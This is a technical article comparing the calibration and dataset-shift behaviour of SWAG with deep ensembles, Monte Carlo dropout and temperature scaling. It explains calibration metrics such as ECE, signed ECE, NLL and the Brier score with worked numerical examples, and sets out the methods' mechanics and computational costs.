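# Calibration and Dataset-Shift Performance of SWAG Compared with Deep Ensembles, Monte Carlo Dropout and Temperature Scaling

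## Calibration, dataset shift and the scores used to measure them

A neural network classifier normally gives each class a probability, and people act on those probabilities. A hospital might send scans to a radiologist when the predicted class has a low probability, and accept the network's predictions for the rest. This is safe only if predictions made at 95% are right far more often than predictions made at 60%. Conventionally trained networks often fail this requirement, even when they classify very well.

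To improve calibration, temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw outputs by one number chosen on validation data. Monte Carlo dropout averages several predictions from one network, randomly switching off some of its units each time. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that a single training run passes through near its end, samples networks from that distribution and averages their predictions. SWAG needs roughly one training run, while an ensemble needs one per member, so SWAG would be the more efficient choice if its probabilities were nearly as good. The answer depends on the test data and the score, and both are easy to get wrong.

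### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the confidence. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.67, and doubling all three raises it to 0.87. The predicted class doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. This is the basic reason a network can be accurate and still have bad probabilities.

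*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the predictions made with that confidence is correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The network is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

Ordinary training encourages overconfidence. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. If the first class in the example above is the true one, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 without changing any decision. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising its confidence is an easy way to reduce the loss further. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a standard set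 of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, its test loss rose while its test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalization (a layer that rescales internal signals during training) and in networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim to have shown causation.

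That picture dates from 2017 and is now partly out of date. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some newer architectures were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that recent classifiers were underconfident, where the older networks had been overconfident. On ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, the convolutional network ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 9.4 percentage points on average, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer, with 81.8% accuracy, was off by only 3.8 points. A method that only lowers confidence therefore improves calibration in some networks and worsens it in others.

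### Familiar, shifted and foreign inputs

Calibration depends on both the network and the data distribution, so the same network can be well calibrated on one test set and badly calibrated on another.

The easiest test uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, called in-distribution or i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) data. Good results show that the predicted probabilities are reliable when new data also comes from that source, which is rarely a safe assumption in deployment.

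Dataset shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution a model encounters in use. In the most common experiments, the classes stay the same and the inputs change, so every test input still has a correct label. Researchers often create the shift artificially. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to test images, each at five strengths. Other test sets contain shifts that arose naturally. ImageNet-V2 is a new sample of photographs collected with the original ImageNet procedure, and the WILDS collection draws on real applications such as satellite images and product reviews. Accuracy nearly always drops under shift. Ideally, confidence drops by the same amount, so that users can tell the predictions have become less reliable. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and in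 *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that a network whose confidence matches its accuracy on the original data can still be confidently wrong on shifted data.

An input may also belong to none of the classes the network was trained on, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Every class the network can predict is then wrong, so accuracy and any other score that needs a true label are meaningless. Ovadia and colleagues instead examine the confidence of the predictions and their entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal probability. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying such inputs by their higher uncertainty. Papers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen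 OOD input receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input.

Papers use "OOD" in different senses. Ovadia and colleagues use it for both shifted images and images from outside the trained classes, while other benchmark papers use it for shifted data with known classes. In the narrower sense, OOD inputs are only those outside every trained class. A network trained to recognize cats but not house numbers can do well on blurred cats and badly on house numbers, so a result for "OOD performance" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of data was tested.

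### Expected calibration error, with and without a sign

The most widely used measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n test predictions into M groups, called bins, by their confidence. Within each bin $B_m$ it compares accuracy with average confidence, and it weights each gap by the share of predictions in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

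Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at confidence 0.95 and gets 51 right. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.65 and gets 28 right.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

ECE ignores the signs and adds 0.06 to 0.02, which makes 0.08. Confidence therefore differs from accuracy by eight percentage points on average, but ECE does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

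Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, drop the absolute value to recover the direction:

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

In the example this gives −0.06 + 0.02 = −0.04. The value is negative when overconfidence predominates and positive when underconfidence does. The direction matters in practice because lowering confidence to correct overconfidence will make underconfidence worse. Seligmann and colleagues also regard overconfidence as arguably the worse fault in safety-critical work.

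Hekler and colleagues tested their recent classifiers on distorted ImageNet images and found that ECE fell as the distortions got stronger, although accuracy also fell, as expected. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and these networks started out underconfident, so the shift cancelled part of their original calibration error. The lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that the networks handle distorted images better than clean ones.

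Signed ECE equals overall accuracy minus overall average confidence, which here is 0.79 − 0.83 = −0.04. This is because multiplying a bin's accuracy by its size gives its number of correct predictions, and multiplying its average confidence by its size gives the sum of its confidences. Adding these up over all bins and dividing by the total number of predictions gives the overall averages. Signed ECE therefore does not depend on the choice of bins, but errors in opposite directions cancel. If the network had got 32 of the 40 less confident predictions right instead of 28, their accuracy would have been 0.80 and the weighted gaps −0.06 and +0.06. Signed ECE would then have been zero, while ordinary ECE would have risen to 0.12.

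Seligmann and colleagues found that ECE and signed ECE were nearly equal in size for most of their models, because most were overconfident almost everywhere or underconfident almost everywhere. Reporting both scores, as they do, is still sensible. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of signed ECE, and a wide gap between the two indicates that a network is overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others.

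### What the bins do to ECE

The same cancellation affects ordinary ECE, but less severely. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups in the worked example fall into different bins, and ECE is 0.08. With two bins, both groups fall into the upper one, their gaps partly cancel, and ECE for the same 100 predictions drops to 0.04. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes more generally that a bin can hide opposite errors.

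Using too many bins causes the opposite problem, inflating ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network makes every prediction at a confidence of almost exactly 0.7, and each prediction has its own bin. Each bin's accuracy is then either one or zero, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for correct predictions and 0.7 for wrong ones. ECE is about 0.42, even though the network has no calibration error. Nobody uses bins that small, but any bin with few predictions adds some of this noise.

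Modern networks also place most of their predictions in the last few bins, which therefore determine nearly the whole score (*Understanding Model Calibration*, 2025). A common response is to set the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) found that, under this scheme, rankings of recalibration methods on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, changed much less with the number of bins. Binning still varies between papers. Seligmann and colleagues use ten equal-width bins and Minderer and colleagues use 100 equally filled ones, so their ECE values are not strictly comparable.

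A tiny change in a model's predictions can cause a large change in its calibration error, and choosing better bins does not fix this. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A predictor that gives both a probability of 1/2 of being a 1 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead predicts 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, the exact calibration error jumps from zero to 0.499, because every input at 0.499 is a 0 and every input at 0.501 is a 1. Binning makes the result depend arbitrarily on the number of bins. The measured error is zero with an odd number, because both predictions fall in the middle bin, but 0.499 with an even number, because the boundary at 1/2 separates them.

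*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a known result that no estimator of squared ECE is reliable in general. If a predictor's outputs cover some interval around 1/2, then for any estimator there is a data distribution on which its average answer is wrong by at least 1/8, however large the sample. Guaranteeing accuracy requires an assumption, such as that the gap between confidence and accuracy does not change sharply as confidence changes. Chatterjee and Barber consider that assumption mild for ordinary classifiers. Under it, their own measure, which sorts the predictions and multiplies the errors of neighbours, comes close to the true value without using bins. The SWAG comparisons of 2019 to 2023 predate this measure.

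Published ECE values are still useful despite these problems. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, and the ranking of methods remained stable. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, which presumably keeps the bins well filled. But Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that the bias of ECE can differ between models, so a comparison may be unfair even when the bins are the same. A gap of several points between two methods probably reflects a real difference in calibration, but a gap of half a point may not.

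A useless predictor can also get a perfect ECE, and no binning scheme can fix this. In a two-class task with equally common classes, a predictor that always answers 50-50 has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. Ovadia and colleagues make this point about a predictor that ignores its input and returns the overall class frequencies, as do Gopalan and Hu. Ordinary ECE also checks only the probability of the predicted class, not how the rest is divided among the other classes.

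### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

The remedy for the useless predictor is a score that also rewards telling the classes apart. Two are standard. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the training loss from earlier, averaged over test data:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the true label of input $x_i$. Some papers report the log-likelihood, the same number with the opposite sign. The Brier score takes the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which puts 1 on the true class and 0 on the rest:

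$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p(k \mid x_i) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

Lower is better for both. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score in this form, whereas Ovadia and colleagues and Ashukha and colleagues also divide by the number of classes. The two conventions differ by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

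Both are *proper* scoring rules: no forecast has a lower expected score than the true probabilities. Both are in fact strictly proper, which means that any other forecast does worse. Shading the probabilities up or down therefore cannot pay in expectation. Berta and colleagues set out how such a score splits into two parts:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}$$

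An ideal remapping of the predicted probabilities would remove the calibration error from the loss. The remaining loss is the refinement error, which reflects how well the network separates the classes.

In the worked example, suppose the task has two classes and accuracy at each confidence level does not depend on which class the network predicts. The 100 predictions then have an NLL of 0.542. Replacing the confidences, 0.95 and 0.65, with the observed accuracies, 0.85 and 0.70, lowers the NLL to 0.498. The difference of 0.044 is calibration error, and the remaining 0.498 is refinement error. The predictor that always answers 50-50 has a lower ECE than the network, but its NLL (0.693) and Brier score (0.5, against the network's 0.335) are much worse.

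The same split also explains how these scores can mislead. Suppose that in a two-class task, one network makes every prediction with 0.99 confidence and is right 97% of the time, while another makes every prediction with 0.80 confidence and is right exactly 80% of the time. The first has an NLL of about 0.15 and the second about 0.50, yet the first is overconfident and the second is perfectly calibrated. A lower NLL can therefore come entirely from higher accuracy. Across many networks and averaging methods, Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy. Deep ensembles usually classify more accurately than their members, so an ensemble's lower NLL is not by itself evidence of better calibration. Ashukha and colleagues recommend comparing log-likelihoods only at each method's optimal temperature, which removes the part of the calibration error that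 rescaling can fix.

NLL also penalises confident mistakes heavily. In the worked example, nine wrong answers at 0.95 confidence account for half the total loss from all 100 predictions. The penalty has no upper limit, so a few extreme errors or mislabelled test images can decide a comparison. The Brier score cannot exceed 2 per prediction, but according to Ovadia and colleagues it is not very sensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

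Training with a proper loss does not ensure a calibrated network. Minderer and colleagues note that such a loss guarantees calibration only at its minimum and with unlimited data, and real training meets neither condition. Berta and colleagues tracked the calibration and refinement errors that make up the loss while a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the two reached their minima at different times. Stopping at the lowest validation loss was a compromise that minimized neither error.

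### Averaging over many plausible networks

Temperature scaling accepts one trained network and adjusts its confidence. SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles start from a different thought: the training data do not single out one setting of the weights. Many settings fit about equally well and disagree elsewhere. Bayesian model averaging uses all of them, each weighted by its probability given the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

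$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

The integral can't be computed exactly for a network with millions of weights, so in practice practitioners average the predictions from S sampled weight settings $w_1,\dots,w_S$. If one network gives a cat a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, the average is 0.55, so their disagreement produces low confidence. Seligmann and colleagues describe the hope that the networks' predictions will agree on inputs like the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so that confidence is lower on the unfamiliar inputs.

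The confidence of an averaged prediction can never exceed the average confidence of its members. Averaging therefore helps when the members are overconfident. If they are already underconfident, like the recent classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested, it lowers their confidence further, and any gain in accuracy widens the gap between confidence and accuracy even more. How far confidence falls depends on how much the sampled networks disagree, and SWAG, dropout and ensembles obtain their samples in very different ways.

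## How SWAG, dropout, ensembles and temperature scaling produce probabilities

### Fitting a Gaussian to the end of a training run

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves all the weights $w$ a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each weight update. Practitioners usually reduce it towards the end of training so that the weights settle. SWAG, introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019), takes a trained network and keeps training it at a constant, fairly high learning rate. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights keep moving around a region of low loss, and the training program records their values at regular intervals.

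For the CIFAR datasets, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded the weights once per epoch after epoch 160, which gives about 140 checkpoints. For ImageNet, they downloaded trained networks, trained them for ten more epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 and recorded the weights four times per epoch.

From C checkpoints $w_1,\dots,w_C$ the program keeps two running averages, one of the weights and one of their squares. Together they give a mean and a variance for every weight:

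$$w_{\text{SWA}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} w_i, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\Bigl(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} w_i^2 - w_{\text{SWA}}^2\Bigr)$$

The squares apply to each weight separately. The mean is a usable network, and using it alone is an older method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA). "Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization," which introduced SWA, argues that ordinary SGD stops at the edge of the set of good solutions and that the mean lies nearer the middle. SWAG also estimates the spread of the weights around that mean.

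Separate variances miss something, because weights often move together. If one weight rises whenever another falls, changing both in that pattern may leave the loss low, while changing either alone may not. A full covariance matrix would record every such pair, but a network with ten million weights would need around $10^{14}$ entries. SWAG keeps a cheap substitute. At each checkpoint the program subtracts the running mean from the current weights and stores the difference, $D_i = w_i - \bar{w}_i$, discarding all but the last K of these deviations. (K counts deviations here, not classes.) With the deviations as the columns of a matrix $\hat{D}$, the second part of the covariance is

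$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\,\hat{D}\hat{D}^{\top}$$

Maddox and colleagues used K = 20 for image classification. The name "low-rank" refers to the fact that this part can only describe movement along combinations of those 20 stored directions. SWAG's distribution over weights is then a Gaussian with half the sum of the two parts as its covariance:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\Bigl(w_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

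Drawing a network from it never requires building the large matrix:

$$\tilde{w} = w_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\,z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat{D}\,z_2$$

The entries of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The vector $z_1$ has one entry per weight, so it perturbs each weight independently. The vector $z_2$ has only $K$ entries, which all the weights share, so it moves the weights together in patterns that occurred during training.

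Batch normalization layers use means and variances measured on training data, and the old measurements don't fit a sampled network's new weights. Each sampled network therefore needs training data run through it to measure them again before it is used. Maddox and colleagues used a random 10% of the training set for this on ImageNet. When they skipped the step for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, the negative log-likelihood was clearly worse.

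The last step is to average the predicted probabilities. In most of their experiments, Maddox and colleagues averaged 30 sampled networks. On CIFAR-100, about three samples were enough to match the likelihood of the single SWA network, but stable accuracy took about 30.

### The calculation for one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight, whose values at four checkpoints are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The mean is 1.0. The mean of the squares is 1.02, so the diagonal variance is 1.02 − 1.0² = 0.02.

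This example simplifies the low-rank part slightly by measuring all four deviations from the final mean. They are −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0, their squares add up to 0.08, and dividing by K − 1 = 3 gives a variance of 0.0267. Averaging this with the diagonal variance of 0.02 gives 0.0233, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.153. SWAG would therefore draw most values of this weight between about 0.85 and 1.15.

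The final mean isn't available during training, so the real algorithm measures each deviation from the running mean. Here the running means are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which give deviations of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0 and a low-rank variance of only 0.0167. The difference matters much less with 140 checkpoints than with four, because by then the running mean has nearly stopped changing.

A second weight shows what $z_2$ does. It takes the values 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 2.0, so it always moves opposite to the first and has the same variance. With only the diagonal part, SWAG would sample the two weights independently and often raise both at once, which never happened in training. The low-rank part adds a covariance of −0.0267, which SWAG halves to −0.0133. The sampled weights then have a correlation of −0.57, compared with −1 for the checkpoints.

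### What sets the width of the Gaussian

SWAG halves the sum of the diagonal and low-rank parts because both contain the variance of each weight, so adding them counts it twice, as 0.02 + 0.0267 does in the example. Maddox and colleagues also tried other factors with a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, and one half worked best over several repetitions. Halving restores the variances to about the right size, but as the two-weight example shows, it also halves the covariances, which only the low-rank part contains. The weights in SWAG's samples are therefore less strongly correlated than those in the checkpoints.

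The learning rate has a larger influence. Consider one weight with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where h is the curvature, and let the gradient carry random noise of variance $s^2$ from the choice of batch. One SGD step multiplies the weight by $(1-\eta h)$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2 s^2$. In the long run the variance V of the weight must stay the same from one step to the next:

$$V = (1-\eta h)^2 V + \eta^2 s^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = \frac{\eta s^2}{h(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{2h}$$

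The approximation holds for small steps. The variance is large in flat directions, where $h$ is small, as a Bayesian would want, because the training data barely constrain the weights there. But the variance is also proportional to $\eta$, so doubling the learning rate roughly doubles it even when the data and the network are unchanged.

For some simple models, there is a learning rate at which this spread matches the true Bayesian posterior. Maddox and colleagues computed that rate for two real networks and got values around 4, far larger than a practical rate of 0.1. The theory behind the formula assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the solution, but they measured curvatures from −272 to 3,580 in a 164-layer residual network, even at the end of training.

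The shape of SWAG's Gaussian comes from the training run, while its overall width depends on the learning rate, which the user chooses. The evidence for the shape is fairly good, but it covers only the few directions along which the checkpoints spread out. In the same 164-layer network, the loss rose slowly along directions where SWAG's variance was large and quickly where it was small. Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a randomly chosen direction. They suggest choosing the learning rate by likelihood on validation data, which somewhat weakens SWAG's claimed advantage over temperature scaling, that it needs no validation set.

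### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. It randomly turns off units of the network for each training example, so no unit can rely too heavily on the others. At test time, standard dropout turns every unit on, multiplies the weights by the probability that a unit stayed on during training, and makes one prediction.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep dropout on at test time without changing the trained network. Each pass draws a new mask, a random choice of which units are off, and the final prediction is the average over all passes.

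Standard dropout and Monte Carlo dropout give different probabilities at test time. In a two-class problem, the prediction can be written as a single logit z, the first class's logit minus the second's, so that the probability of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose two units each contribute 2 to this logit and each stays on half the time. Standard dropout halves both contributions, giving a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Under Monte Carlo dropout, the four equally likely masks give logits of 4, 2, 2 and 0, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, which average 0.81. Monte Carlo dropout is less confident here because it averages after the softmax instead of before it.

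Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure as approximate Bayesian inference. Switching off a unit is the same as setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so random masks define a probability distribution over weight matrices:

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Here M holds the trained weights and p is the probability that a unit stays on. Ordinary dropout training provably brings this distribution as close as possible, by a standard measure of distance, to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a probability model over functions.

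A posterior should narrow as more training data arrive, but dropout masks stay equally random because the dropout rate p is a fixed setting. This is a weakness of the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) object that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data. When the dropout rate has not been tuned to the data, they find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights. Tuning the rate helps, but Gillis and Trappenberg point out that it controls both the strength of regularization during training and the amount of uncertainty at test time. These may require different values.

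Maddox and colleagues put dropout before every weight layer and tried rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. A rate of 0.05 worked best on validation data for two of their architectures. None of the three rates gave reasonable performance on the 164-layer residual network, so some comparisons of SWAG with dropout have no dropout result for that network.

### Deep ensembles and MultiSWAG

A deep ensemble takes the plain average of the probabilities predicted by M networks, and needs no distribution over weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train the networks with the same architecture on the same data, and recommend M = 5 as a default. The networks differ only in their random initial weights and the random order of their training examples.

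Every member of a deep ensemble trains on the same data. Bagging, the classical alternative, draws a new training set for each member by sampling with replacement, which makes the members more different. But each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling made the members differ enough to be useful. Their recipe also includes an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples with small changes chosen to increase the loss. Ovadia and colleagues simply trained ten networks from independent random starts. They also tried up to 50 members and found that five gave most of the benefit.

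Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present it as an alternative to Bayesian methods. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is correct and averages over several only because the data haven't yet identified it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do well even if none of them is right. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reply that this describes some kinds of ensemble but not deep ensembles, whose members share one architecture and are separate attempts to find the best weights for it. With enough data, the members would converge on one solution, as a Bayesian average would. In their view, a good estimate of the integral in the Bayesian average depends on including networks that make different predictions and doesn't strictly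 require an accurate sample from the posterior.

If that is right, there is no reason to choose between SWAG and an ensemble. Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG trains M networks from independent starts, fits a separate SWAG Gaussian at the end of each run, and draws S networks from each Gaussian:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \tilde{w}_{m,s})$$

The paper uses S = 20. Each Gaussian describes one basin, a connected region of low loss, and the independent runs reach several basins. MultiSWA, the paper's less compute-intensive variant, keeps only the mean of each Gaussian and averages the predictions of those M networks, so it needs the same computation at test time as an ordinary ensemble.

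### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling leaves the weights alone. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.67 at temperature T = 1 and 0.51 at T = 2. Raising T spreads the probability more evenly, and the classes approach equal probability as T grows. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the classes with the highest logits. Temperature scaling can therefore correct both underconfidence and overconfidence, whereas averaging helps only with overconfidence.

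Temperature scaling preserves the order of the logits, so it doesn't change the predicted class or the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. They also show that temperature scaling doesn't require the logits, because raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and renormalizing them gives the same result. It can therefore also be applied to the averaged output of SWAG, dropout or an ensemble.

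Guo and colleagues choose the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on a set of labelled validation data. For the network in the worked example on calibration, assuming a two-class problem, the best temperature for its 100 predictions is about 1.59.

| | Before | After, T = 1.59 | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the first 60 predictions | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
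| Confidence of the other 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| NLL | 0.542 | 0.508 | |

The first group is now almost perfectly calibrated. The second was already underconfident and has become more so, because a single temperature can't lower confidence in one group and raise it in the other. Temperature scaling still removes about three quarters of the calibration error in the NLL. An ideal remapping would have reduced the NLL to 0.498.

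Mattei and Loureiro describe the best temperature, T, as the one at which the network's actual average loss on the validation data equals the average loss expected if its predicted probabilities were correct. In the example, both are 0.508. The two match on that dataset, but T does not change when the data shift and the actual loss rises. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

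Fitting T is easy because the loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the validation set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, as can happen when the set is small, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the network would become completely certain of its predictions. Mattei and Loureiro suggest avoiding this by keeping T at or above 1, though that would also prevent correcting an underconfident network.

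Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, but it often calibrates a network better than methods that fit many. Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 16.5% for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. They also tried matrix scaling, which replaces division by the temperature T with a full linear transformation of the logits. With 100 classes, matrix scaling had 10,100 parameters to fit on 5,000 validation images, and the error rose to 25.5%. According to Mattei and Loureiro, later work with careful regularization has made matrix scaling competitive.

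### Costs

| Method | Training runs | Copies of the weights to store | Passes per test input | Use of validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ordinary tuning |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | Needed to fit T |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 30 or 128 in the main image tests | Dropout rate |
| SWAG | 1 | K + 2, so 22 at K = 20 | 30 | Optional, for the learning rate |
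| Deep ensemble | M, usually 5 or 10 | M | M | Ordinary tuning |
| MultiSWAG | M | M(K + 2) | 20M | As for SWAG |

The table shows that SWAG requires less training than an ensemble but more storage and more computation at test time. If a trained network already exists, the table overstates SWAG's training requirement. On ImageNet, SWAG took ten extra epochs, against 90 for the full training run of a 50-layer network in the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues. The 22 stored copies mostly take up disk space, because they don't have to stay in the graphics processor's memory. SWAG's main disadvantage is at test time, when it needs 30 passes per input and an ensemble of five needs five. SWAG also has the batch-normalization step, which on ImageNet means running 30 networks over a tenth of the training data each, equivalent to three passes through the whole set. This step is needed only once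 if the user keeps the results.

Maddox and colleagues therefore recommend SWAG when training time is limited but prediction time is not. Their example is large medical images, where predictions can run in parallel and needn't be immediate. For a service that answers millions of requests a day, the extra prediction time could easily outweigh the training time saved.

Dropout's forward passes at test time are independent, so with enough hardware they can run in parallel and take no longer than one. Ovadia and colleagues saw little further gain beyond about five passes, although they used 128 for their main image results. They also tested a version that applies the random masks only just before the last layer, which reduces computation because only that layer has to run repeatedly. Temperature scaling needs labelled data but almost no computation. Guo and colleagues found the best T in about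 ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

Because the methods need such different amounts of computation, the choice of budget can favour any of the averaging methods. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at equal computation, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with M times the training computation. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether to match training or test computation. Five training runs per method would give SWAG the same resources as MultiSWAG, while five test passes per method would limit SWAG to five samples instead of 30.

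### Why averaging reacts to the input

Averaging and temperature scaling differ in the information they use, as well as in the computation they need. In the earlier two-class problem with a single logit, three networks might produce logits of 2, 2 and 2 on input A, and 5, 2 and −1 on input B.

| Input | Logits of the three networks | Their probabilities | Average probability | Mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
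| A | 2, 2, 2 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88 | 2 |
| B | 5, 2, −1 | 0.99, 0.88, 0.27 | 0.71 | 2 |

The average probability is lower on B because the networks disagree there. A temperature applied to the mean logit can't reproduce this difference, because the mean logit is 2 for both inputs and every temperature gives them the same probability. If the correct probabilities were 0.88 for A and 0.71 for B, a temperature of 2.18 would correct B but also lower A to 0.71.

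The example also shows why it matters that these methods average probabilities. Averaging the logits instead would give both inputs a confidence of 0.88, so the confidence would no longer reflect the disagreement.

In practice, temperature scaling starts from one network rather than a mean, and this can be worse. Suppose that network is the first of the three. Its logit is 2 on A and 5 on B, so it is more confident on B, where the other networks disagree with it. At T = 2.18 its confidences are 0.71 on A and 0.91 on B. Averaging the three networks reverses this order, but no temperature can do so in a two-class problem, because dividing two numbers by the same positive T never changes which is larger.

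Several groups have tried to remove this limitation by training a second network to choose a temperature for each input, as Mattei and Loureiro mention in their review of extensions. But the second network also learns from examples, and if those resemble the original training data, it may not choose a sensible temperature for an unfamiliar input.

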